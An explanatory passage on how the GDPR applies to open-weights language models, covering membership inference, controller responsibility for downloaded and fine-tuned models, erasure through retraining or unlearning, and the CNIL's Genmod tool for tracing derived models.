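Membership inference does not fit neatly under any of these questions. The EDPB lists it among the attacks a developer should consider, but its importance depends on what membership reveals. If a clinic's model was trained on someone's letter, membership may reveal that the person was a patient, whereas a stranger learns little from the fact that a model was trained on someone's public blog. Even in the clinic's case, a membership test on a single letter is unreliable.

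### Who answers for a downloaded model

The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the person or organization that decides why and how to process personal data. A downloaded model may have several controllers. The original developer is responsible for collecting the corpus and training the model. A clinic that fine-tunes the model on its letters is responsible for using those letters and for how it runs the finished assistant.

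If the weights contain personal data, the EDPB expects the clinic to check whether the developer trained the model lawfully. The clinic should consider where the data came from and whether a court or authority has found a violation. The check should be more thorough when the clinic's use of the model could create greater risk for people whose data is in the training set. The developer's declaration that it complied with the law may count as evidence but is not conclusive.

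Such a check is difficult when the developer keeps its corpus secret. The law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* notes that it would take considerable effort. Under Hamburg's view, the clinic would avoid most of this work, because only the developer is responsible for violations during training. Under the EDPB's approach, the clinic could also disregard those violations if someone had shown that the model was anonymous.

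The GDPR excludes purely personal or household activities, so some people who hold copies of a model have no duties under it. Someone who runs a model on a laptop for their own amusement may be outside its scope, even if the model file contains a stranger's phone number.

The rules for organizations are still incomplete. The CNIL has promised further guidance on the obligations of those who supply or use non-anonymous models, and Digital Watch's *French data protection authority sets out 2026 GDPR and AI guidance agenda* lists this guidance among the CNIL's plans for 2026.

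### Erasure after copies have spread

If Jane Doe successfully asks for her number to be erased, the developer can delete it from the corpus and train a new version of the model. The CNIL says developers should consider doing this unless it would be disproportionate, which depends mainly on how sensitive the data are and how much harm a leak could cause. Developers can combine several requests into one round of retraining. They normally have a month to respond and can extend this by two months for complex requests.

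Other measures are less effective. A deployer can filter her number out of its assistant's answers, but the number stays in the model's weights. The deployer usually cannot retrain the original model without her data because it does not have the training data. Unlearning changes the weights, but the number may still be recoverable.

If a developer trained a model unlawfully, the EDPB says that an authority may order the developer to delete part of the dataset, the whole dataset or the model itself, provided that the order is proportionate. The order would not delete copies that other people have already downloaded.

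Article 19 of the GDPR requires a controller to tell each recipient of personal data about an erasure unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Under Article 17, a controller that made the data public must also take reasonable steps to inform other controllers that the person wants copies erased. A developer of open weights often does not know who downloaded them, so it may be able to do little more than publish a notice and contact the platforms that host them. The CNIL suggests contracts that require users to switch to updated versions, but such a term is hard to enforce against anonymous downloaders.

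Genmod, a tool the CNIL released in November 2025, uses public information from Hugging Face to trace which models developers built from others. The version described in the CNIL's *AI: the CNIL updates its traceability tool for open-weights AI models* (2026) updates its data weekly. If Jane Doe's number is in one model, Genmod can help identify other models that may have inherited it. Someone still has to test each one, because later training may have removed the number. Private copies will not appear in the search.

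Released weights cannot be recalled, so it is most useful to act on objections before release. The EDPB and the CNIL suggest leaving a reasonable period between assembling the corpus and training on it, so that people can ask for their data to be removed. This helps only if they know the developer has their data.
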